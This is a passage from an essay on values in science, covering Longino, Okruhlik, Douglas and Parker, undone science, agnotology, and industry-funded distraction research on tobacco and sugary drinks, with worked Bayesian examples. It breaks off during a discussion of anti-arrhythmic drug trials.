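Longino's most detailed example is a dispute about human origins. Archaeologists have found chipped stones near the remains of early human ancestors, and in the 1960s many anthropologists believed that men had made them for hunting. Scientific American's *The Theory That Men Evolved to Hunt and Women Evolved to Gather* describes the theory, known as Man the Hunter, that hunting drove much of human evolution and that women did not hunt. According to this theory, hunters needed their hands free, which favored walking upright. They also had to plan and cooperate, which favored larger brains and language. Once men could fight with weapons, they no longer needed large canine teeth.

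In the 1970s, anthropologists including Nancy Tanner and Adrienne Zihlman gave women who gathered plants the leading role in human evolution. On their account, pregnant and nursing women needed extra food, which became harder to find as human ancestors moved from forests to open grassland. Women invented digging sticks and containers well before anyone chipped a stone, and later used stones to pound roots and break open seed pods. They also proposed that canine teeth shrank because females preferred to mate with less aggressive males.

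Both accounts explain the same stones, teeth and skeletons. In the University of Delaware's *Woman the Hunter*, the anthropologist Sarah Lacy points out that ancient toolmakers did not sign their work, so researchers cannot tell whether a man or a woman made a particular stone tool. An anthropologist who assumes that men's activities drove human evolution will take a sharp stone for a hunter's tool, while one who assumes that women's activities did will take it for a tool for preparing plants.

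The account a researcher accepts also affects what they investigate next. Someone who accepts the hunter account has reason to look for cut marks on animal bones and ask how groups of men coordinated a hunt, while someone who accepts the gatherer account has reason to look for plant residue on the stones and ask how mothers fed their children. Longino thought that both accounts relied on an assumption about whose work mattered, and that the available data did not decide between them. She did not claim that the gatherer account was true.

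Evidence from living people still requires assumptions. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner, who has spent more than forty years with hunter-gatherer groups, says in Noema's *The ‘Man The Hunter’ Myth Won’t Go Away* that women provide most of the food by gathering. This supports the gatherer account only if early human ancestors lived much as these groups do. Lacy challenges a more basic assumption, that men and women in the distant past did different work. Supporters of the hunter and gatherer accounts both relied on it, so neither side had much reason to attack it.

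Several philosophers think that Longino draws the wrong conclusion from gaps in the evidence. Susan Haack objects that wanting the world to be a certain way is no reason to believe that it is. Harold Kincaid says that scientists who face a gap should do more research, not fill it with moral or political values. Gannett replies that Longino never recommends settling a scientific dispute on ethical or political grounds, but argues that no formal rule admits epistemic values while excluding other values.

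Kincaid's advice would help with part of the dispute about the stones. Residue can show whether someone used a stone on meat or roots, whatever the archaeologist thinks about women. It cannot show who used the stone, but a careful archaeologist could decline to say. A defender of the value-free ideal might therefore blame both camps for claiming too much and tell them to state their assumptions openly, much as Betz tells scientists to be open about the chance of error. This is good advice, but scientists can follow it only for assumptions they have noticed, and Longino says they usually take the important ones for granted.

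### Five ways to study aggression

People with different values drew the two incompatible accounts of human evolution from the same evidence, which fits what Menon and Stegenga call a bifurcation point. Longino's book *Studying Human Behavior* (2013) deals with a case in which the conclusions are often compatible. She examines five approaches to human aggression and sexuality. Some researchers compare twins to estimate the influence of genes as a whole, some look for particular genes, some study the brain, and some study families and other social surroundings. A fifth group tries to combine several kinds of cause.

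Each approach divides the possible causes differently. In the simplest kind of twin study, researchers compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. If the aggression scores of identical twins correlate at 0.60 and those of fraternal twins at 0.35, the researchers double the difference of 0.25 and attribute 50 percent of the variation in aggression to genes. They attribute another 10 percent, the rest of the identical twins' correlation, to surroundings that twins share. The remaining 40 percent covers everything else, including measurement error.

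These figures depend on background assumptions, notably that identical twins do not grow up in more similar surroundings than fraternal twins in any way that affects aggression. They also group income, neighborhood and parental discipline under "shared surroundings". A researcher who studies families would separate those causes but might not measure genes at all.

The two researchers are therefore answering different questions. The twin researcher asks how far genetic differences account for differences in aggression within a population. The family researcher might ask whether harsh punishment makes children more aggressive. If every parent in the population punished children equally harshly, punishment would account for none of the variation in aggression, even if it made all the children more aggressive. A newspaper would therefore be wrong to report the twin study as proof that parenting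 does not matter.

Longino describes the same difficulty in research on how organisms develop. Scientists hold the environment constant to study the contribution of genes, so they learn nothing about the contribution of the environment. Studies that hold genes constant likewise reveal nothing about what genes contribute. She concludes that one process may have several correct accounts that cannot be combined into a single theory. Her conclusion resembles Lacey's claim that different strategies reveal different things, though Longino does not trace the differences to one dominant set of social values.

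A defender of the value-free ideal can accept the aggression case more easily. Compatible answers to different questions do not count as a bifurcation point, so the defender can treat the choice among the five approaches as part of choosing a research agenda. The case also shows less about contextual values, because the choice of approach need not depend on them. A court that wants to predict violence and a charity that wants to prevent it have reasons to fund different studies, but a geneticist may run twin studies just because she trained in that method.

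### A community that can criticize itself

Longino asks whether a scientific community can expose the assumptions that carry contextual values, rather than asking individual scientists to rid themselves of those values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four norms for such a community. It must provide venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and its members must change their beliefs over time in response to criticism, which is called uptake. It must also have public standards to which critics can appeal, and give its members tempered equality of intellectual authority.

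The norm of equality has been the most controversial. Alvin Goldman objected to giving everyone equal authority on scientific matters, but Wray (1999) argues in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology* that critics such as Goldman have misunderstood the norm. Longino says in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) that the norm is meant to stop a group from reaching agreement by using its power or excluding people who disagree. It does not give people equal authority on every matter regardless of their training or record. Everyone's point of view counts at first, but a person can lose equal standing by refusing to engage with criticism.

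Archaeology gives some reason to think that this helps. Gannett describes an essay by Alison Wylie and Lynn Hankinson Nelson on what happened as more women entered the field. Archaeologists had assumed that they could learn little about women's activities in the past, because women had worked with perishable things such as baskets. The women who joined the field asked new questions, and closer attention to women's activities proved the assumption wrong.

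An assumption that everyone in a community shares is harder to detect. Longino admits that a community with excellent procedures may even reinforce such an assumption, because it appears to have survived criticism. She suggests listening to other communities, though the one that could expose the assumption may not exist yet. Scientists need not drop an exposed assumption unless it conflicts with their data, aims or other assumptions, but they do need to be less confident in it.

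Kitcher charges that this view ends in relativism, since it seems to make knowledge whatever a community accepts. Wray replies that Longino distinguishes knowledge from opinion by the process that produced it, and that a theory must still fit the world to count as knowledge. Douglas objects that norms for a community do not help an individual scientist judge which arguments are good. She adds that someone could accept all the norms and still hold the value-free ideal, by treating criticism as a way to find values and remove them.

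### Whether the norms apply to agenda choice

Longino wrote her norms mainly for assessing claims, and a decision to study malaria is not a claim about malaria. The norms protect criticism of evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. The purpose of this criticism is to turn opinion into knowledge.

Longino counts the aims of research among a community's public standards, and says that those standards are open to criticism. She also argues that truth cannot be a community's only goal, because "it is not sufficient to direct inquiry". Biologists, for example, may want truths about how organisms develop or about how their parts work, depending on what they mean to do with the answers. If aims are public standards, critics may challenge them just as they may challenge an assumption about hormones.

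But the standards also limit which criticisms a community has to answer. Longino says that it need attend only to criticism that affects whether it achieves its goals. Suppose a malaria doctor tells dermatologists who want to cure baldness that they should be saving children. His objection does not affect whether they will find a cure, so on a strict reading they may ignore it. Longino allows people to criticize one goal by reference to another, so he would do better to appeal to something else they value, such as relieving serious suffering, but he cannot do this if curing baldness is all they care about.

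The uptake norm is also weaker when applied to research agendas. It requires scientists to change what they believe, but a funder can agree that malaria research deserves more money without providing any. Douglas mentions a rival account by Miriam Solomon that does cover the distribution of effort. Solomon holds that a community should divide its work among theories in proportion to their empirical successes, and should not let effort cluster around one theory for purely social or political reasons. However, this rule only covers dividing effort between theories, so it does not help a funder compare research on malaria with research on baldness.

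Longino's norms therefore affect the research agenda mostly through who takes part, as they did in archaeology. That can bring in neglected questions, but it leaves open how a community should choose among them when its members disagree. Such disagreement is likely to last. In an exchange described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet Kourany urged philosophers of science to promote socially progressive values, and Ronald Giere answered that people in a democracy are unlikely to agree on what those are. *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge* argues that Longino's view ultimately relies on a form of political liberalism. If so, someone who rejects that form of liberalism may also reject her rules for settling disagreements.

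### Whether the two kinds of value can be separated

In 1990, Longino treated simplicity and explanatory power as clear examples of constitutive values. By 1996 she doubted that the usual list of such values was purely cognitive, in the sense of leading to truth. She compared Kuhn's list with six standards she found in the work of feminist scientists and philosophers: empirical adequacy, novelty, a preference for theories with many kinds of entity, a preference for mutual over one-way causes, applicability to human needs, and the diffusion of power. Only empirical adequacy, which is close to Kuhn's accuracy, appears on both lists.

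Longino's best example concerns simplicity. Economists have often treated a household as a single decision-maker, with a head who wants what is best for everyone in it. A rival model treats the members as people with different interests and unequal power. The first model is simpler because it contains fewer kinds of agent. Suppose both fit the data equally well. Simplicity is a reason to believe the first only if simple theories are more likely to be true. Without evidence that they are, an economist who insists on simplicity obscures inequality within families. Longino makes a similar point about consistency with accepted theories, which is a good guide to truth only if the accepted theories are true.

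Longino concludes that scientists can't treat the traditional standards as neutral in every context. She does not say that simplicity is always politically harmful, or that her second list should replace Kuhn's.

One reply is that Longino has shown only that the list of epistemic values was too long. A defender of the value-free ideal can drop simplicity and keep accuracy and internal consistency. This makes the distinction easier to defend, but it leaves scientists with fewer ways to choose between theories that fit the same data. Another reply is that a standard can have political effects without being political. The value-free ideal forbids only using social values as reasons, and an economist may prefer the simple household model because its equations are easier to solve. Longino could answer that his motive makes no difference to the family members his model leaves out. That is true,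 but it shows that the ideal fails to prevent a harm, not that the economist has violated it.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould also favored explanations in terms of interaction, but said that this was just good science and had nothing to do with feminism. Longino accepts that if the world contains many kinds of thing that affect one another in complex ways, everyone should adopt these standards. Gannett thinks that listing epistemic and non-epistemic values works well enough without a definition, and that it matters more to work out how the two kinds interact. Her own example suggests that lists can go wrong too, because Robert Boyle and other early members of the Royal Society trusted gentlemen most as witnesses to experiments, and so would have counted social rank as a sign of reliability.

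Longino doubts that scientists can sort their values into constitutive and contextual ones, but this doubt hardly affects the choice of questions. She still separates reasons for studying something from reasons for believing it, and says that applicability to human needs and the diffusion of power are more relevant to deciding what to work on than to deciding what is plausible.

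## Whether the choice of question affects the answer

Defenders of the value-free ideal think that evidence alone settles the answer to a research question, so they can allow values to guide the choice of question. A funder may pay for a malaria trial for moral reasons, but if the trial shows that the drug works, that result also holds for people who reject her morals.

Hempel gave the usual argument for this view in 1966, when he wrote that scientists may invent hypotheses freely but can accept them only after critical scrutiny. In *The Epistemic Impact of Theorizing*, Dellsén calls this argument the Confinement Defense, because it confines bias to the stage where people come up with theories.

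### Okruhlik's argument

Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, argues that even a perfectly fair test cannot remove the influence of values from what scientists accept. Her argument has three premises:

1. Scientists cannot hold a theory up to nature and read off "true" or "false", and they cannot compare it with every possible rival. They compare it with the rivals that somebody has proposed and developed far enough to test.
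2. Social values influence which theories people propose and develop.
3. A fair comparison picks out the best of the theories compared, but it cannot pick one that nobody has proposed.

A theory may be chosen because its strongest rival was never proposed. Okruhlik imagines a series of theories about female behavior, all produced by men in a deeply sexist society. Scientists might compare these theories flawlessly and still end up with the best of the sexist ones, which would then look better supported as it passed more tests.

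One of Okruhlik's real cases concerns fertilization. Biologists long described the sperm as burrowing into a passive egg. Electron microscopy later suggested that the egg grows small projections that clasp the sperm and draw it in. Photographs of sea urchin eggs published in 1895 had already shown these projections, but biologists largely ignored them until recent decades. The newer account was still controversial when Okruhlik wrote, but her argument only requires it to be a serious rival that biologists could have considered much earlier, whether or not it is correct.

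A lack of rival hypotheses also affects which experiments scientists run. Okruhlik describes a study in which the primatologist C. R. Carpenter removed the dominant males from a group of rhesus monkeys to find out whether those males kept the group in order. He did not remove other monkeys for comparison, so he could not tell whether losing them would have disturbed the group just as much. Like Longino, Okruhlik thinks that scientists rarely notice background assumptions like Carpenter's until somebody proposes an alternative.

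Laudan argued that values are not needed to choose between theories, because scientists never face more than a handful of serious candidates and can eventually find good evidence for preferring one. Okruhlik replies that this explains how scientists choose among the candidates, but not why those particular theories became candidates.

### A worked example

Suppose the parasitologist finds that the children who never become seriously ill with malaria mostly live in a few villages. She is considering two explanations, an inherited trait (A) and antibodies from earlier infections (B), and assumes that exactly one is right. She starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. She thinks that this pattern of villages had a probability of 0.2 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each starting probability by the probability of the data, then divide by the total:

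A = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 0.67

She would reasonably report that the children have probably inherited a protective trait. But now suppose a colleague suggests that those villages have a milder strain of the parasite (C), which would give the data a probability of 0.6. If all three explanations start with equal probability, the results change:

| Explanation | Probability of the data if it is true | Final probability without C | Final probability with C |
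|---|---|---|---|
| A: inherited trait | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| B: antibodies | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| C: milder strain | 0.6 | not considered | 0.67 |

Both calculations use the same data, and neither contains a mistake. Suppose the company funding the research sells vaccines and was interested only in how children's bodies resist the disease, so nobody proposed C. The company's commercial interests would then have helped to put A first, although no one used them as evidence for A.

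### What the defender can say

A defender of the ideal can reply that the relation between the evidence and the hypotheses has not changed. The data have a probability of 0.2 under A whether or not anyone has thought of C, and A is twice as probable as B in both calculations. The reply is correct, and it means the parasitologist has not violated the ideal. But a doctor wants to know whether the children have an inherited trait, not just whether that is more likely than antibodies, so for her the difference between 0.67 and 0.22 is large.

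Dellsén thinks that Okruhlik made her argument too easy to resist. Okruhlik holds that scientists can only say that a theory is better than its available rivals. But they often say that a theory is true or very probably true, as they do about the double-helix structure of DNA. A defender of the value-free ideal could therefore reject her conclusion by rejecting that premise.

Dellsén therefore gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on it. He argues that learning of a plausible new theory is itself a kind of evidence about the old ones. Einstein reported no new experiments when he published special relativity in 1905, and physicists gathered very little new evidence about it over the next decade. They still lost confidence in Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory, which relied on an invisible medium called the ether. This was reasonable because they had learned that another theory could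 explain the same facts. So if values make scientists more likely to look for rivals to some theories than to others, those values will affect how probable scientists should think each theory is.

The defender's best answer is that a careful scientist always reserves some probability for explanations nobody has thought of. The parasitologist might begin with 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for "something else". But to update these figures, she needs to know how probable the data would be if some other explanation were true, and she cannot work this out without knowing what that explanation is. If she guesses 0.15, halfway between the figures for A and B, the probability of A becomes 0.53. If she guesses 0.6, it becomes 0.33, and the probability of "something else" becomes 0.5.

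Reserving probability for unconsidered explanations makes her less overconfident, but she has to guess how much to reserve, because her data cannot settle it. To guess well, she would have to ask how widely people had searched for explanations. A hypothesis that has survived a search by people with many different interests deserves more confidence than one whose only competitors came from a single company's research. The defender's remedy therefore requires scientists to consider how the research agenda was chosen, even though that choice was supposed to be irrelevant to the strength of the evidence.

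Dellsén gives two examples of values affecting which rival hypotheses scientists propose. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that lung cancer might cause smoking, by causing an unconscious irritation that people relieved with cigarettes. Fisher smoked, distrusted government regulation and accepted a fee from the tobacco industry. The second example comes from Elisabeth Lloyd, who reviewed 21 evolutionary explanations of the female orgasm and found that 20 assumed it was an adaptation, not a by-product of some other trait. She blamed this partly on evolutionary biologists' general preference for adaptive explanations, and partly on the assumption that female sexuality is like male sexuality. Fisher's bias was easier to correct, because other scientists could test the hypothesis he had added but cannot test one that nobody has proposed.

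It is unclear how often missing rival theories change what scientists accept. The book review *Biology and Society* agrees that Okruhlik is partly right but points out that many of her examples come from areas where the evidence was extremely thin. Theories of human origins leave much more room for neglected alternatives than, say, the claim that blood circulates.

Okruhlik's argument is also about theories, whereas the shared concession is about questions. A funder who chooses malaria over baldness does not remove any explanation from malaria research, and the drug trial will have the same result whether or not anyone studies baldness. The argument applies when the wording of a question excludes possible answers. For example, "Which gene protects these children?" rules out a milder parasite as the explanation, which "Why do these children stay well?" would allow. Defenders of the value-free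 ideal can therefore safely let values guide the choice between unrelated topics, but their position is weaker when they extend the concession to detailed research questions, as Betz does.

### Direct and indirect roles for values

The scientists Okruhlik describes do not set out to favor any theory, but someone can also choose a question or method to get a particular answer. Douglas intends her replacement for the value-free ideal to rule this out while leaving scientists free to choose projects for moral reasons.

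Douglas distinguishes two roles that values can play in a decision. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for the choice. Her examples are a scientist who takes up a project because the subject interests her and one who rejects a method because it would make primates suffer. In an indirect role, a value only helps determine whether the evidence is sufficient, as in the argument from inductive risk.

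Douglas allows social and ethical values a direct role in choosing projects and methods, but only an indirect role in describing data and judging hypotheses. This might seem to let a company that wants its chemical to look safe choose its method for that reason, as long as it then interprets the results impeccably. Parker (2023), in *The Epistemic Projection Approach to Values in Science*, cites several philosophers, including Douglas, for a rule that forbids this: scientists must not design a study that will almost certainly reach a particular conclusion whether or not that conclusion is true.

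Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that weakly mimics the hormone estrogen, shows how a choice of method could affect the answer. Begley, in *Science for Sale?*, reports a count by *Chemical & Engineering News* in which none of the 13 studies funded by chemical companies found harm to laboratory animals or tissue, while 153 government-funded studies did. She says that one way to get a reassuring result is to choose an animal that is insensitive to estrogen, and that two large industry-funded studies used the Sprague-Dawley strain of rat.

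If a strain of rat barely responds to estrogen, its rats will probably look healthy after exposure to bisphenol A whether or not the chemical is harmful. Suppose a study of such rats has a 95 percent chance of finding no harm if the chemical is dangerous and a 98 percent chance if it is safe. Finding no harm is then very weak evidence of safety. Parker describes Daniel Steel's standard for a genuine test, which is that a study should be likely to produce a result against a hypothesis if the hypothesis is false. This study would fail that standard because it would probably support the claim that the chemical is safe even if the claim were false. Researchers can check for the problem by giving some of the rats a known estrogen. If those rats do not react either, the study cannot show that bisphenol A is safe.

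Using this strain does not prove that anyone meant to hide a danger. According to the Food Packaging Forum, Trevor Butterworth, in a 2014 Forbes article, criticized scientists who had called Sprague-Dawley rats insensitive but kept accepting grants for bisphenol A studies that used them. One can judge whether the researchers' test could have detected harm without knowing their motives.

Motives are a bigger problem for the rest of Douglas's distinction. Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, finds that she explains it in three ways: as a contrast between the direct consequences of a choice and the consequences of error, between intended consequences and the consequences of error, and between values that are reasons in themselves and values that help decide whether other reasons are sufficient. These explanations sometimes conflict. If scientists wrongly declare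 a pesticide safe and cancer rates rise, the cancers are a consequence of their error but also a fairly direct consequence of what they said. Douglas replies that the distinction is mainly about the logical role a value plays, and that one can often detect an improper role by seeing whether a scientist changes her claims when new evidence arrives.

This method works better for conclusions than for questions. A scientist who refuses to abandon a refuted claim reveals her bias, but one who never asks whether a chemical affects unborn animals has no contrary result to explain. The rule against rigged studies does not cover her either, because she has not run a study. Reutlinger (2020) similarly argues that several kinds of bias in sponsored research, including biased experimental design, are wrong for evidential reasons, but leaves open whether the same account covers a sponsor's choice of topic.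 One omission may do little harm, but if most sponsors have similar interests, they can bias a whole body of research.

### Parker's epistemic projection

Parker proposes a way for research to serve social aims without violating the value-free ideal. Before a study begins, scientists and the people who will use it translate a social aim into a precise research problem. The problem specifies what to find out, along with preferences and constraints about how to do so, without mentioning the social aim. Scientists justify every later choice as a way of solving this problem. Parker calls the translation epistemic projection, by analogy with projecting a solid object onto a flat surface.

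In her main example, regional planners are deciding where to build housing. They want to avoid plans that would lead to power shortages or deaths in hot weather, so they offer climate scientists up to $150,000 to study future summers and ask for results within nine months. Together they write the following brief:

| What the planners care about | What the brief tells the scientists |
|---|---|
| Power shortages and deaths from heat | Estimate how much more often very hot days, heatwaves and runs of hot nights will occur by mid-century |
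| Underestimating the heat would be worse than overestimating it | Where some risk of error is unavoidable, risk overestimating |
| Most heat deaths occur when people cannot cool down at night | Give priority to accuracy about hot nights |
| The plan must be politically acceptable and consistent with other government decisions | Use the government's official weather data as the baseline |
| The results must be usable even though precise prediction is impossible | Report a decrease, or an increase of under 50, 50 to 150, or over 150 percent |

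The scientists might then choose a climate model that is unlikely to underestimate heatwaves and spend time improving how it simulates night-time temperatures. They can justify these choices by citing the brief, and a second team that had never heard of the planners could make much the same choices from the brief alone.

Parker rejects any brief that leaves no room for a genuine test. Suppose planners who oppose all development insist on a climate model known to exaggerate warming, so that the study will predict extreme heat whatever the truth is. This brief fits the planners' values perfectly, but it rules out such a test. The original brief also favors one kind of error, but under it the scientists can still find that heatwaves will become rarer.

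### Whether projection rescues the ideal

An obvious objection is that Parker has only relabeled the values. The planners' preference for overestimating heatwaves sounds scientific, but they hold it because they do not want people to die. Parker answers that she has changed where the values enter rather than what they are called. A preference for vegan food is a dietary preference whether someone holds it for moral or medical reasons. Similarly, a preference about errors is a preference about how to seek knowledge, whatever the reason for it.

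Her answer satisfies the letter of the ideal, which forbids using social values as reasons inside research but allows them to have causal effects on what researchers do. As Parker points out, if the ideal ruled out such effects, nearly all research on COVID-19 would be illegitimate, because people chose to do it partly for practical reasons.

The ideal in Douglas's sense also applies to deciding whether evidence is strong enough to accept a claim, and here Parker's answer is less complete. The scientists can say that they applied the standard in the brief, but if someone asks why the brief has that standard, they cannot fully answer without mentioning deaths and power shortages. Parker concedes that her approach does not refute Douglas's view that science has no internal, non-arbitrary way to decide how much evidence is enough. She has the planners and scientists make that decision earlier,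 when choosing the research problem.

The separation is hardest to maintain when something unexpected happens. Whoever writes the brief for the study of rats given dioxin could tell toxicologists to risk calling a harmless change cancerous rather than miss a real cancer, but could not anticipate every ambiguous slide. Parker allows researchers to revise the brief if they notice another way to serve its original aim, but they would have to consult the social aim again. If they did this often, her approach would differ from Douglas's mostly in procedure.

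Projection can also lead to conflicting answers. Suppose another group of planners is more worried about paying for power stations that nobody needs, so it asks scientists in its brief to risk underestimating the heat. Two teams could then use the same uncertain evidence and reach different answers, with one reporting that heatwaves will increase by 50 to 150 percent and the other reporting an increase of under 50 percent. If both present these as plain findings, they contradict each other because of a difference in values, which Menon and Stegenga call a bifurcation point. The contradiction disappears if each team says which way it preferred to err.

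Parker requires scientists to publish the brief and say which choices they made because of it, so a careful reader could see its influence. Parker also admits that her approach will disappoint anyone who wants values to make no difference to how scientists pursue a given question. She thinks it shows that the usual version of the ideal cannot satisfy them either, because a well-chosen research problem can serve a social aim as effectively as values used openly during the research.

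Projection is more useful to people who support the ideal in order to keep experts from imposing their own values on the public. In the housing example, the planners supply the values, and anyone who disagrees with them can read the brief and ask for another study. But Parker does not require scientists to involve anyone else in writing the brief or to disclose the values behind it. She considers requiring disclosure, but cites some evidence that the public may unfairly distrust scientists who reveal their values. Without disclosure, a developer could learn that the study leaned toward overestimating heat, but not whether the planners had asked for this or the scientists had decided it themselves.

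## Research left undone and the evidence that results

Okruhlik's argument concerns a single comparison, in which a theory may win because nobody proposed its strongest rival. Funders can have a similar effect on a whole literature. Suppose they pay for a hundred trials of malaria drugs and two trials of mosquito nets. Even if all 102 trials were sound, doctors would know far more about drugs than about nets.

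Bravo and Elliott, in *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, distinguish the influence of corporate money on individual studies from its influence on the scientific literature. A company that wants a reassuring result from one study can choose an insensitive strain of rat. It can also influence the literature by funding some studies and not others, without interfering in the design of any of them.

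### Undone science

In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the term for areas of research "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" that social movements or other civil society groups often think deserve more work. They expect these gaps to follow a pattern. Research is expensive and powerful people decide where much of the money goes, so scientists tend to produce knowledge that suits those people. There are exceptions, because funders disagree with one another and scientists can do some research without grants.

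One of their cases is about air pollution. Gwen Ottinger, a member of the team, spent two years as a technical volunteer with environmental groups in California and Louisiana. People living next to refineries and chemical plants suspected that the fumes were making them ill, but could find little research they trusted on the question. Some began to sample the air themselves with buckets, cheap devices that an engineering firm had designed in 1994. A bucket takes in air for only a few minutes, so residents could use one during an accident or a flare, when the air seemed worst.

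Regulators usually took a 24-hour air sample every sixth day to get a broad picture of air quality. In Louisiana, they compared the results with legal limits on the average concentration over eight hours or a year. Air from a benzene cloud that passed in fifteen minutes would make up only about one percent of a 24-hour sample, and regulators took no sample on five days out of six.

Because activists and regulators analyzed their samples by the same laboratory method, a government laboratory could check the buckets, and the activists could then answer the charge that the chemicals came from the buckets themselves. Comparing the samples with legal limits caused more trouble. In 2001, activists announced that a sample taken near a refinery in New Sarpy, Louisiana, contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. A state official, Jim Hazlett, complained about claims of this kind because the limit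 applies to an average over time, not to a few minutes of air.

Hazlett was right about the comparison, but his answer did not help the residents, who wanted to know whether short bursts of pollution were harming them. After residents of another town, Norco, found high concentrations of toxic chemicals, Shell began an extensive monitoring program there in 2002, but it too was designed to measure long-term averages. Shell could therefore collect accurate data for years without learning how the bursts affected anyone's health.

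### Three kinds of ignorance

The historian of science Robert Proctor coined the word "agnotology" for the study of ignorance. Proctor (2008), in *Agnotology*, distinguishes ignorance that is the starting point of inquiry, ignorance that results from selection, and ignorance that somebody has deliberately produced. Chapman (2025), in *Agnotology*, explains the word more narrowly, as a term for deliberate deception.

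Scientists do not fully know how the malaria parasite evades the immune system because research has not got that far. Ignorance about short bursts of benzene exposure looks more like a result of selection, since regulators built their methods around averages and may not have meant to hide anything. A company that learned the bursts were dangerous and then paid for studies of averages to keep attention away from them would be producing ignorance deliberately.

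In Galison and Proctor's conversation *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, one of them remarks, "When you're shining a light on something, almost everything else remains in the dark." Researchers therefore cannot avoid leaving most subjects unstudied. To show that somebody kept a subject unstudied on purpose, a historian needs evidence of motive, such as a company's internal letters. Motive matters for deciding whom to blame, but a doctor who needs the missing study is no better off if it is missing by accident.

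Ignorance can also be the right choice. Kourany and Carrier (2020), in *Science and the Production of Ignorance*, note that Proctor allows for "virtuous" ignorance, which researchers accept because of their values. The Nuremberg Code, for example, strictly limits experiments on people, so scientists who obey it give up what they could have learned by breaking it.

### Tobacco and the other causes of lung disease

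The best-known example of deliberately produced ignorance is the tobacco industry's response to evidence that smoking causes cancer. Cigarette companies set up their first research body in the United States in 1954. According to Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence*, such organizations suppressed unfavorable research and paid for "distraction" research on topics such as air pollution to draw attention away from tobacco.

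Much of the research the companies promoted was about real dangers. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn 2025) lists asbestos, air pollution, coal smoke and, less plausibly, early marriage among the causes of lung disease that the industry publicized. One industry body publicized the work of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who testified in court that asbestos, rather than smoking, had made patients ill. Asbestos does cause lung disease, so research on it was worth doing.

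Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) reported that the scientists who took the industry's money included Nobel Prize winners and members of the National Academy of Sciences. Proctor points out in his conversation with Galison that when the tobacco companies called for "more research" as a form of denial, they could claim to be acting in the name of science.

A newspaper reader who saw ten accurate reports about asbestos and air pollution for every one about cigarettes would learn some useful facts. But she could easily conclude that cigarettes are a minor cause of lung disease, or that scientists are still looking for the main one.

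### How accurate research can distract

O'Connor and Freeborn argue that even a perfectly rational reader can be vulnerable to this technique. They draw on historical cases and probability models, not experiments on people. Their main case is Coca-Cola, which funded and publicized research on the benefits of exercise while evidence was growing that sugary drinks contribute to obesity. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized the company's influence in 2017 but did not accuse the researchers of fraud or bad science.

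In one version of the model, a reader begins with a probability of 0.6 that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 0.4 that inactivity does. She treats the two causes as independent. Suppose she thinks that obesity would rise with probability 0.9 if both causes are at work, 0.8 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is. Her beliefs should then change as follows:

| What she has learned | Probability that sugary drinks are a cause | Probability that inactivity is a cause |
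|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Obesity has risen | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Obesity has risen, and inactivity is a cause | 0.63 | 1 |

The rise in obesity at first makes both causes more probable, because either would help explain it. When she learns that inactivity is a cause, she has less need of sugary drinks to explain the rise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that sugary drinks are also a cause is then (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.63. Statisticians call this "explaining away". In the same way, someone who is sneezing becomes less sure that she has a cold when she hears that the pollen count is high.

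O'Connor and Freeborn argue that the reader can be harmed even if she has learned something true and reasoned correctly, because the company chooses which truths she hears. She gets plenty of evidence about inactivity and little about sugary drinks, and may therefore oppose a policy she would have supported if she had seen both.

In their example, however, the effect is limited. The rise in obesity had made the reader more confident that sugary drinks were a cause, and the research on inactivity reverses most of that increase, leaving her at 0.63, slightly above where she started. If good trials had already convinced her that sugary drinks were a cause, with a probability of 0.99, the same calculation would leave her at about 0.99. This kind of distraction works best on people who have little direct evidence about the company's product, so it matters a great deal whether anyone has funded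 research that would provide it.

O'Connor and Freeborn also model beliefs about how strong each cause is. A reader who comes to think inactivity has a stronger effect may have to lower her estimate of the chance that sugary drinks alone would raise obesity, from 0.8 to 0.5 in their example. This result depends on her keeping several other beliefs fixed, including how likely obesity is to rise overall. If she had good trials of sugary drinks, she would have reason to keep the 0.8 and revise another belief.

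Companies can also draw attention to the harmful effects of a policy they dislike. O'Connor and Freeborn give the example of wind power, which reduces global warming but can kill birds. Suppose the climate benefit is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.8, while the harm to birds is worth −1 and has a probability of 0.5. The expected value of building the turbines is 0.3. If a new study raises the estimated probability of harm to 0.9, the expected value falls to −0.1, even though the climate estimate hasn't changed. The equal weights are only illustrative, and someone who cared much more about the climate would still want the turbines.

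Companies with opposite interests may partly correct one another. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded research linking dietary fat to heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research linking heart disease to sugar. But this only happens if each industry has a rival that can fund research. In Norco, no industry stood to profit from finding out what short bursts of benzene do to people.

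### The anti-arrhythmic drugs

In the tobacco case, a company paid for research on a different question. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) describes how companies can also shift the answer to a single question by funding some of the scientists already working on it.

Their example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, so in the 1970s many cardiologists thought these drugs might prevent them. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make irregular heartbeats worse, and his group tested them by counting deaths. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more enthusiastic and measured whether the drugs made patients' heartbeats more regular. They could do this in days or weeks, whereas a study of survival took years and cost far more.

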